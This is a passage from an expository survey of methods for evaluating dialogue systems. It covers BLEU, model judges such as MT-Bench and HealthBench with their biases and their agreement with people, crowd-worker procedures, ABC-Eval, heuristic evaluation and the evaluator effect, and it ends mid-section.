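BLEU comes from machine translation, where two good translations of a sentence usually have many words in common. The program takes all the single words, pairs, triples and quadruples of neighbouring words in the system's reply. For each length *n*, it works out the proportion Pₙ that also occurs in the reference reply, and then combines the four proportions:

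BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty lowers the score of replies that are shorter than the reference. BLEU-2 counts only matching words and pairs of words, and takes the square root of the product of the two fractions. For the absurd reply "When was the party?" and the reference "When was the break-in?", three of the four words and two of the three pairs match, so BLEU-2 is √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. BLEU-4 is 0 because the only sequence of four words doesn't match, which makes the whole product zero. Newer versions add a small constant to prevent this.

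*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of the opposite error. One friend suggests seeing a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and the system's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The system's reply is sensible, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no words with the reference. This is an extreme case of the one-to-many problem, because the two good replies mean opposite things.

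To find out how often this matters, Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one drawn at random, three chosen or written by different programs, and one written by a human. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two whose ratings hardly agreed with the others'. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the scores, not their size.

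| Compared with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE, a word-overlap metric from summarisation | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Similarity of average word meaning | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no metric's correlation with human ratings was distinguishable from zero. The two halves of the panel agreed almost perfectly, so noise in the human ratings can't be the reason. But the samples were small. With 100 replies, a correlation of 0.2 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.38, so the order of the metrics on Twitter is uncertain.

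Part of BLEU-2's modest correlation with human ratings on Twitter came from punctuation and common words such as "the", which carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU also gave higher scores to replies about as long as the reference, while the volunteers' ratings hardly depended on length.

The metrics based on word meaning clearly separated some dialogue models on both datasets, with narrow confidence intervals. But on Ubuntu these metrics had no detectable relation to human judgement, so the separation alone did not show that they could tell good models from bad ones. Liu and colleagues thought BLEU might do better where a reply has few valid wordings, for example when a program turns a fixed message into a sentence.

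Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied factual questions in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*. They built PolyBench, a set of 24,883 questions about a university, and used BLEU to score answers to the open-ended ones. They tested models with and without retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. Five experts also rated 100 randomly sampled responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Each cell in the table shows the average without retrieval, then the average with it. "Fine-tuned" models had extra training on material from the university.

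| Model | BLEU-2 | Experts: helpfulness | Experts: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.19 → 0.35 | 3.70 → 3.11 | 3.53 → 3.27 |
| GLM4-9B | 0.19 → 0.31 | 3.64 → 3.19 | 3.58 → 3.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 3.12 → 3.11 | 3.12 → 3.14 |
| LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned | 0.28 → 0.43 | 2.41 → 2.58 | 2.62 → 2.74 |
| GLM4-9B, fine-tuned | 0.28 → 0.44 | 2.93 → 2.95 | 2.84 → 2.99 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.26 → 0.40 | 2.99 → 2.78 | 2.99 → 2.92 |

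BLEU rose in all six cases. Expert ratings fell noticeably for the first two models and barely moved for the rest, relative to the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. It raised BLEU for LLaMA3-8B without retrieval from 0.19 to 0.28 but lowered helpfulness from 3.70 to 2.41. Chen and colleagues also tested each model with a few worked examples in the prompt, for a total of 18 combinations of model and method. Across the published averages for these combinations, BLEU-2 and helpfulness have a correlation of about −0.6.

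Retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 57% to 78% and LLaMA3-8B's from 35% to 76%, so the models were getting better information. But part of the rise in BLEU may come from copying. Many of the reference answers came from the university's own documents, and a model that repeats a passage from those documents will match the reference's wording whether or not the reader finds the answer helpful.

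### Model judges and MT-Bench

A model judge doesn't need a reference reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways of using one. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two replies and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one reply, for example out of 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a correct solution, which helps with mathematics.

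MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding. Six models answered all of them. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

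These percentages exclude ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. Random choice would produce 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. It was about 70% for closely matched pairs and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models ranged widely, from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chat assistant. The same judge would have shown lower agreement on six models of similar quality.

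Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to people who had voted differently from the model. These voters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The reasoning may have included something they had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

### Position, length and family resemblance

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked judge models to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since the answers were often nearly equal in quality. A simple remedy is to ask for a verdict in each order and count a win only if the two agree.

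One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of it, which made the answers longer without adding information. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but the test is easy to repeat on any judge.

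The evidence for self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models had a self-preference. This is difficult to test because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

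Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty, because researchers can compare a judge's estimate of a model's accuracy with the true accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found that some judges substantially overstated the accuracy of models from their own provider. The cause may be shared mistakes rather than style, since a judge that has learned the same mistake as a related model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct.

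Judges can be unreliable even when they score one reply at a time. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts, asking them to score each reply from 1 to 10. The scores varied when the same judge rated the same reply again. They also clustered near the top of the scale. Two of the judges gave an average between 7 and 8 even to replies that had lost a comparison with another reply.

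### How judges fared in 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies report that a model judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked whether chatbot replies broke particular rules. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators and 0.76 among the annotators. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, the corresponding values were 0.63 and 0.56. However, its annotators saw the judge's written evidence before deciding, which may have brought their answers closer to the judge's.

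*DialFork* (2026) compared 13 judges on 428 conversations and chose one. On 25 held-out conversations, this judge agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other on two questions, and less on a third. Because there were so few conversations, the interval around one of the figures for agreement between annotators ran from 0.28 to 0.86.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 automatic judges on 1,994 items. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Of those, only 27 also passed a stricter test, which required their kappa with individual annotators to be similar to the annotators' kappa with each other, which averaged 0.80. Unlike correlation, this test detects judges that are consistently too generous.

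Some automatic judges seem to outperform humans only because of how researchers make the comparison. Researchers often compare people with each other one at a time but compare the judge with the average of several people. That average is easier to match because it is less noisy. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.5, and a judge measures the same quality with as much noise as one person. The average of five people has a reliability of 5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 0.83, so the judge's correlation with that average will be √(0.5 × 0.83), or about 0.65, which is higher than the 0.5 between two people even though the judge is no better than either of them.

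He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, removed this advantage by comparing each person with the median of the other raters. They used summaries and descriptions of computer code, not conversations. Under this comparison, the best judges from three earlier studies scored below the human baseline overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than those judges.

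In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a GPT-5 judge tracked the group's average rating better than 29 of 36 individual participants did, and about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants. Averaging more people's ratings improved the match a great deal, while averaging several runs of model judges helped only modestly. We would expect this if much of a judge's error is a method effect.

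Agreement with human ratings also depends heavily on what the judge assesses. In 13 health studies reviewed by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judge and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. One of the weaker results, 0.48, came from GPT-4o rating the safety of counselling replies. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), on conversations about health misinformation, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with the average ratings of three doctoral students, or 0.72 when only the order of the scores counted. The judge and the students agreed least on how well a reply fitted the individual person, and the students also agreed least with one another on this.

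In one large dialogue study, an older type of metric matched human ratings better than the model judges did. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional writers to compose everyday conversations, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. Language models then wrote alternative next turns, and five annotators compared each with the writer's version. A metric of how close two messages are in meaning correlated at 0.58 with the annotators' content ratings. The best model judge reached 0.40, and three other versions of the judge reached 0.23 to 0.28. The single-word version of ROUGE reached 0.34.

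However, the comparison favoured the older metrics. The annotators were rating similarity to the writer's turn, which is what those metrics calculate, while the judges worked without a reference. A judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with the annotators' ratings of whether a reply was a reasonable way to continue, a question that needs no reference. This may be partly because the ratings hardly differed between models, which leaves little variation for any metric to track.

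### HealthBench and its physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models respond in conversations about health. Each conversation comes with a list of criteria, and a model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each one. To check the judge, OpenAI collected physicians' decisions on the same question. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one reply paired with one criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and in 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed.

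Physicians decided that the reply met the criterion 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them in 77% of decisions. HealthBench therefore uses a measure called macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that the physicians confirm) with recall (the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the judge finds):

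F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge that always answers "met" has an F1 of 2 × 0.77 × 1 / 1.77, or 0.87, for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.44.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which, according to Borgohain and Mariathas, means it agreed with physicians roughly as well as the physicians agreed with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a random sample of about a tenth of the cases and found 0.707, so the figure is reproducible.

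Whether a judge scores higher than the physicians depends on the sample and the calculation. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the full set and scored each physician against the others on the same case. The physicians scored 0.672, and a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, used only 52 of the conversations. In that sample, the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728, and the judges scored 0.667 to 0.674.

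The check also covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, while most HealthBench criteria are specific to one conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used the same judge to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria were conversation-specific. *MeditronFO* suggests that the distinction matters, because Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the general ones. A model's HealthBench score therefore depends on the judge, and *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them all.

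### When a judge mistakes practice for homework

A language model judge can score the same conversations well on one question and badly on another. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 500 conversations between university students and course chatbots. They used language models to score several kinds of student behaviour and checked the scores against their own ratings of 248 conversations, 100 of which a second person also rated.

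GPT-5 did well at recognising whether students were exploring a subject or just looking for answers. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with the human ratings when it classified one exchange at a time, but only at 0.47 when it read the whole conversation. Reading the whole conversation also lowered the correlation for students' resistance to hints, from 0.67 to 0.49.

Agreement was much worse for assignment dependency, the extent to which a student is working through set homework. Here the models read the whole conversation and scored it for four signs: copied questions, a series of unrelated problems, requests for answers without follow-up, and time pressure. On a five-point scale, the model ratings averaged 3.00 and the human ratings 1.49. The model and human ratings were within one point of each other in only 55% of conversations, and GPT-5's correlation with the human ratings was 0.31.

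The gap was widest for MEDS2004, an optional tool that let medical science students practise with past exam questions. Kobler and colleagues report that computational methods flagged 72% of its conversations as assignment-related, while human raters found only 7%. The two figures may not be comparable, because in the paper's table of results, 72 is the average model score on a scale from 0 to 100, while 7% is the share of conversations that people rated above the minimum. The disagreement is still large, because a practice tool that presents one exam question after another produces numbered questions and abrupt changes of topic even when nobody is cheating.

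A simple program that searched for phrases such as "Question 1" or "due tomorrow" matched the human rating exactly in 82% of conversations, compared with 38% for GPT-5. But people had given 81% of the conversations the lowest rating, so a program that always gave the lowest rating would have done almost as well. The phrase search got the general level of the ratings right, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.35, hardly better than GPT-5's, so it was not much better at identifying which conversations involved homework. Similarly, subtracting 1.5 points from every model rating, a correction based on human labels, would fix the average but leave the conversations in the same poor order.

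### Ranking systems and judging single replies

Researchers can calculate the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings from individual replies or from each system's average scores, and the results can be very different. In this invented example, people and a metric score three replies from each of three chatbots.

| System | Human ratings | Metric scores for the same replies | Human average | Metric average |
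|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chatbot B | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chatbot C | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 4 |

The averages match exactly, so the system-level correlation is 1. Across the nine individual replies, the correlation is 0. Within each chatbot it is −1, so the metric gives its highest score to the worst reply.

A high system-level correlation supports using the metric to choose between chatbots like these. Using it to pick out bad answers for review, block a reply before a user sees it, or choose the best of several drafts requires a high reply-level correlation, preferably measured on replies from the same chatbot. Neither correlation is enough to justify a statement such as "8% of the answers are wrong", which also requires that the metric's scores not be too high or too low overall.

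Automatic judges that score single replies poorly often still rank systems well, because random errors cancel out in an average. If a judge's score for one reply is typically off by one point, its average over 400 replies is typically off by 1/√400, or 0.05 points. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of programming assistants, a judge's kappa with human ratings of coherence was a moderate 0.51. Among pairs of systems that people had rated significantly differently, the judge still put 84% in the same order as people did. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites work on conversational systems by Mehri and Eskenazi, who found a perfect system-level correlation of 1, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

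Errors cancel only if they affect all systems alike. Suppose a second metric matches the human ratings exactly for chatbots B and C but adds three points to every reply from A, perhaps because the judge and A come from the same provider. It would rank each chatbot's replies perfectly but put A, the worst chatbot, first. The BLEU scores on PolyBench had a similar flaw, since retrieval raised some models' scores even though their expert ratings fell.

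*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and had five current models judge 4,000 comparisons between nine systems. The judges agreed poorly with the human votes on single comparisons, with a median kappa of 0.22. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two judges reached 0.889, each reversing two of the 36 pairs. Two others reached 0.667, each reversing six, and the fifth reached only 0.167, reversing 15.

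Two low-cost models, Haiku and Flash-Lite, agreed with the human votes more closely than two larger, more expensive models from Anthropic did. A majority vote of all five judges reversed four pairs of systems relative to the human ranking, which was worse than the best single judges. Nine systems were too few to tell from the rankings whether the judges' errors were random or favoured particular systems, because random errors alone could have produced every tau value.

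High system-level correlations are easier to achieve when the systems differ widely. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) notes that adding a few clearly worse systems raises the correlation without making the judge better at separating the leading ones. It cites research on search engines in which model judges failed to identify the best systems reliably. A charity choosing between two similar versions of its housing chatbot would therefore learn little from a judge's correlation of 0.95 with human ratings across 20 very different systems. It would need to know how often the judge agrees with people when comparing systems about as close in quality as its two versions.

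## Crowd workers, users and experts compared as judges

A metric that matches human ratings is only as reliable as those ratings, which depend on who gives them, whether that person took part in the conversation, and how the evaluator asks the question. "Human evaluation" therefore covers several methods, which can give conflicting results.

### Five ways to question crowd workers

Crowd workers are people whom researchers pay through an online platform to do short tasks. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had them judge chatbots in five ways:

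- Single, per reply: the worker chats with one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting.
- Single, per conversation: the same worker rates the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.
- Paired, per reply: at every turn the worker sees two possible replies, one from each chatbot, and picks the better one. The conversation continues from there.
- Paired, per conversation: the worker reads two finished conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot, and picks the better chatbot.
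- Paired, self-chat: the worker does the same with conversations in which each chatbot talked to itself.

The main system was BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The researchers compared it with three variants. One lacked BlenderBot's minimum reply length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one was trained on Reddit posts without any further training on dialogue. The table shows how often workers chose BlenderBot when asked which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation.

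| Procedure | Against the version with shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the model without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, per reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Single, per conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Paired, per reply | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Paired, per conversation | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Paired, self-chat | 82% | 55% | 66% |

Longer replies won easily when workers saw both versions, but made little difference when they saw only one. Dialogue training mattered most to workers choosing replies in the middle of a conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who has just written the previous message than to someone reading the exchange later. The gap was even wider when the question was which chatbot sounded more human, at 93% for workers choosing replies and 54% for workers reading finished conversations.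 Model size hardly mattered under any procedure. Paired reading averaged 324 judgements, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points around 56%, so chance could explain most of the differences in that column.

The table makes the paired per-reply procedure look stronger by leaving out the first reply and counting each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won most of the remaining turns. If every reply counts equally, the procedure's three figures drop to 63%, 48% and 80%. It is still the best at detecting missing dialogue training, but it falls well behind paired reading on reply length.

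Smith and colleagues regard a higher win rate as a sign of a better procedure because they expected BlenderBot to be the better chatbot. A high win rate shows that a procedure is sensitive, but not that it is valid. Workers who see two replies side by side notice differences in length more easily and may give length more weight than they would in an ordinary conversation, which would be a method effect. Since most users talk to one chatbot at a time, the 55% and 58% from the single procedures could be closer to their experience than the 82% from self-chat.

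Ratings given at the end of a conversation also reflected the later replies more than the earlier ones, which suggests that workers remembered the last few messages best. These single ratings varied with the day of collection, perhaps because different workers were online, so Smith and colleagues collected ratings of all four models at the same time. Comparing this month's average with last year's does not control for this variation.

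The researchers also pooled judgements from the paired per-reply and self-chat procedures. This compromise gave win rates of 80%, 54% and 69%, and didn't beat the best single procedure in any of the three comparisons. The win rates are of little use today because the models are several generations old, and current chatbots seldom produce replies as incoherent as those of the Reddit-only model. But the most sensitive procedure should still depend on how the two systems differ, which an evaluator often doesn't know in advance.

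### Marking behaviours instead of rating quality

A developer can't tell from a consistency rating of 3 out of 5 what went wrong, and two raters may mean different things by a 3. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) introduces ABC-Eval, a method in which annotators instead answer yes-or-no questions about whether each reply shows any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting something the chatbot said earlier, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. The chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it.

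To compare this method with the usual ones, the researchers had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots and rate each one afterwards. Annotators from a commercial firm then marked behaviours in the same conversations, rated each reply, rated each conversation as a whole, and chose between pairs of conversations. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 conversations. Annotators agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings and choices.

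Some of that advantage may come from training. Before marking behaviours, annotators worked through three practice conversations with explanations of their mistakes, and only those who did well on the third could continue. Smaller tasks also seem to have helped. In small pilots with graduate annotators, agreement (measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does) rose from 0.39 to 0.50 after the researchers cut the number of behaviours per task from 4–9 to 1–4.

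The four chatbots form six pairs. The next table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly at the 5% level under each method, with 32 conversations per chatbot.

| Quality | Marking behaviours | Rating each reply | Rating the conversation | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Contradicts itself: 5; repeats itself: 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Shows empathy: 3; lacks empathy: 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
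| Informativeness | Uses facts correctly: 5; gets facts wrong: 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user: 2; is irrelevant: 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Finch and colleagues also tested how well the annotators' judgements predicted the students' ratings of overall quality. Labels for specific behaviours generally predicted these ratings better than the corresponding rating scales did, and choices between two conversations predicted them worst. Errors of common sense, failures of empathy, irrelevance and inconsistency helped predict the ratings. Factual accuracy was a poor predictor, even though "gets facts wrong" was the only behaviour that distinguished all six pairs of chatbots. A developer who relied on the students' ratings could have missed one of the clearest differences between the systems.

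The researchers chose their final set of behaviours after seeing these results, so the advantage may be smaller for other chatbots. Annotating the final set took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 for rating the conversation as a whole and 19.9 for rating every reply. Finch and colleagues still consider a rating of the whole conversation the most efficient measure of overall quality, and recommend adding the behaviours to find specific weaknesses.

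### Having a conversation and reading someone else's

Finch and Choi compared users' ratings of 100 conversations with an expert's. The conversations came from the Alexa Prize, a university competition to build chat systems, and included 20 for each user rating from 1 to 5. The expert, one of the two researchers, had more than three years' experience with dialogue systems. Cohen's kappa between the expert and the users was 0.13. When the researchers reduced the scale to low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), kappa rose only to 0.22. This means the expert and the users agreed on about 60% of the conversations, when chance alone would have produced 49% given how often each side used the two categories.

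The expert was stricter, awarding only three 5s, but strictness alone doesn't explain the low agreement. Conversations the expert rated 1 overall averaged 1.94 on the expert's relevance scores, and those rated 4 averaged 3.89. When the conversations were grouped by the users' ratings instead, the same relevance scores rose only from 2.20 to 3.40. Irrelevant replies may have mattered less to users, or a halo effect may have linked the expert's own scores. Because there was only one expert, the comparison can't separate the effect of reading someone else's conversation from the expert's own taste.

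Users know better than outside readers what they wanted, but they experience the conversation one message at a time, while a reader can go back through the transcript to check for a contradiction. Outside readers' judgements of particular behaviours in ABC-Eval still helped to predict the users' opinions. It may be easier to notice what annoys a user than to guess how annoyed the user was.

Reading conversations also has practical advantages over taking part in them. Several people can rate the same transcript, which lets an evaluator estimate how reliable their ratings are, while only one person can rate the conversation as a participant. Evaluators can also reuse old transcripts when a new system appears. Self-chat, in which a system talks to itself, removes the need for a human speaker, but Smith and colleagues advise some scepticism about it because it doesn't test how the system responds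 to a person.

### What experts and users can each judge

A pharmacist who reads a chatbot's advice can recognise a wrong dose, a missing warning about another medicine, or a recommendation to wait when the symptoms call for a doctor. The patient who asked usually can't, but knows things the transcript doesn't show, such as how long the question took to write, whether they stopped after a third rewording because the answer made sense or because they gave up, and whether the advice solved the problem the next day.

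Crowd workers often lack both an expert's knowledge of the subject and a user's knowledge of what they need from the system. In the BlenderBot study, the workers who chatted were playing characters from two-sentence descriptions, so they had no need of their own that the chatbot could meet. Crowd workers can still judge whether a reply follows from the previous message, because that requires neither expertise nor a personal stake.

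Dialogue researchers also use "expert" for trained annotators, such as colleagues at their own institution, which causes confusion. Smith and colleagues cite work in which these experts and crowd workers reached the same conclusions about which models were better, but the experts agreed more with one another and distinguished more clearly between the models. This is evidence about care and training, but it doesn't show that the experts would notice a wrong dose in medical advice.

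Specialist knowledge matters more in *MentalHospital* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which language models interview artificial psychiatric patients, diagnose them and plan their treatment. The paper compared crowd workers and a general-purpose model judge with psychiatric specialists. All three rated five qualities, including empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

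| Compared with specialists | Crowd workers | General model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.904 | 0.677 |
| Same score | 62.5% | 22.5% |
| Average difference in points | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Weighted kappa is a version of kappa for ordered scales. The version used here counts a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. The crowd workers' scores differed from the specialists' in 37.5% of cases, and the average difference across all cases was 0.375 points, so every disagreement must have been by a single point. Lay people came surprisingly close to the specialists. Five smaller models that Yang and colleagues trained on the specialists' preferences came even closer, with an average weighted kappa of 0.944.

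These comparisons pool all five qualities, so they can't show whether lay people judge empathy as specialists do. On the benchmark, human psychiatrists averaged 1.22 out of 5 for empathy and 4.25 for professional interviewing, while Llama-3-8B, a small general model, scored 2.05 and 2.88. Perhaps the psychiatrists were brusque with a simulated patient, or perhaps the scoring criteria reward explicit expressions of sympathy, which language models produce readily. Finding out which style makes patients feel understood would require asking real patients.

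### Expert inspection of the interface

Experts can also examine the interface rather than the content of the answers. In heuristic evaluation, a few reviewers work through a system independently and check it against a short list of design principles, called heuristics. They record each violation, usually rating its severity, and the evaluator merges their lists. The best-known list, by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, has ten principles, including keeping users informed about what the system is doing and helping them recover from errors.

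Nielsen's list was designed for screens and menus. In *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Langevin, Lordon and colleagues (2021) adapted it to chatbots and voice assistants, using 131 design suggestions from the research literature and comments from nine specialists. Their final list has 11 principles. The additions include keeping track of the conversation's context and being trustworthy, for example by not pretending to be human.

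Langevin and colleagues tested an early version of their list of usability heuristics on a voice application for Amazon's Alexa and on a chatbot that asks hospital emergency patients about their housing, work and health. On the voice application, six reviewers using the new list found 30 of the 42 known problems, while six using Nielsen's list found 23. On the chatbot, reviewers using the new list found 23 of 53 problems, while those using Nielsen's found 29. The researchers then revised their list and recruited eight freelancers to examine the chatbot again. The four using the revised list found 56% of the known problems, and the four using Nielsen's list found 44%.

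That result is weaker than it looks. Some of the revisions covered problems that the first version had missed in the same chatbot, so the second test favoured the new list. The freelancers who used the new list also rated their own experience with heuristic evaluation higher, at 3.75 out of 5 compared with 2.75. The "known problems" were those that reviewers or researchers had identified, so the study can't show how many would trouble an emergency patient.

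*A Comparison of User Testing and Heuristic Evaluation methods* (Maguire and Isherwood, 2019) compared inspectors with users on a shopping website and an airline website rather than a chatbot. Sixteen people with some usability background inspected the sites, while 16 ordinary users carried out set tasks and described their difficulties. The inspections produced 166 different problems and the user tests 36. Of all the problems, 81% came only from inspection, 10% only from user tests, and 9% from both. These percentages imply that about 17 problems were on both lists, so the inspectors found just under half of the problems users ran into.

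Some of the problems that only inspectors reported may be on pages that the users' tasks never reached, since the inspectors could explore freely. Others may not be problems at all. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, call a problem from a user test a true problem, because at least one user had it, and a problem from an inspection a potential one. As a rule of thumb, they say that an inspection early in development finds about half of the true problems, and that about half of the problems it reports are false. User tests also miss problems. They cover only the tasks that the evaluator sets, and a test with beginners won't reveal that experienced users lack a shortcut.

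### The evaluator effect

Lauesen and Musgrove also analysed an experiment in which 17 professional teams evaluated the same hotel booking system, eight by heuristic evaluation and nine by user tests. The teams reported very different numbers of problems, but the two groups did not differ significantly. With so few teams, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference, but much of the variation evidently came from the teams themselves.

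Different evaluators find different problems in the same system even when they use the same method, which usability researchers call the evaluator effect. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videos of user tests. Only 20% of the 93 problems they found appeared on all four evaluators' lists, and 46% appeared on just one. The evaluators all saw the same user behaviour, but each had to decide which hesitations and detours counted as problems.

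*The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of 11 studies, reports that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement here is the number of problems both evaluators found divided by the number that at least one found. If two evaluators each list ten problems and have four in common, they have found 16 between them, and their agreement is 4/16, or 25%. The disagreement appeared among beginners and experienced evaluators, and for both trivial and severe problems. The review attributes it to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Merging the lists also requires judgement, because people disagree about whether two descriptions refer to the same problem.

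The evaluator effect makes it harder to interpret comparisons between methods. The 9% overlap between inspection and user tests on the two websites doesn't prove that the methods find different things, because two evaluators using the same method sometimes overlap even less. Still, the choice of method probably did matter, since lists pooled from 16 people should overlap more than the lists of two individuals. To find out how much it mattered, an evaluator would need to run each method twice with different people and compare the overlap within each method with the overlap between methods.

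### Experts in a development team

Experts often help to build the system and write the criteria for judging it, although published comparisons usually present them as outside judges. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, studied a university team developing a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The first author joined the team for 12 weeks in 2025, observed about 71 hours of its work, and interviewed developers and experts, who were consultants at the university's teaching centre.

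The developers wanted the consultants to provide exemplary conversations, but needed workarounds to collect them and added generated data when there were too few. Experts and developers wrote the evaluation criteria together. The team then combined expert review, the developers' judgement and scores from a model judge. The consultants tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to design criteria. Some also worried about their expertise becoming part of the training data.

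One team's experience can't show how common these problems are, but it affects how we should interpret expert ratings. A tired consultant gives noisier scores. If a model judge applies criteria that developers and experts wrote together, its agreement with those experts shows that both can apply the criteria, but not that the criteria include everything an instructor needs. A consultant who had no part in the project would provide a more independent check.

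### Mistakes and differences of standards

When the HealthBench physicians disagreed, they may have read carelessly or held different views of good medical advice, and these possible causes should be handled differently.

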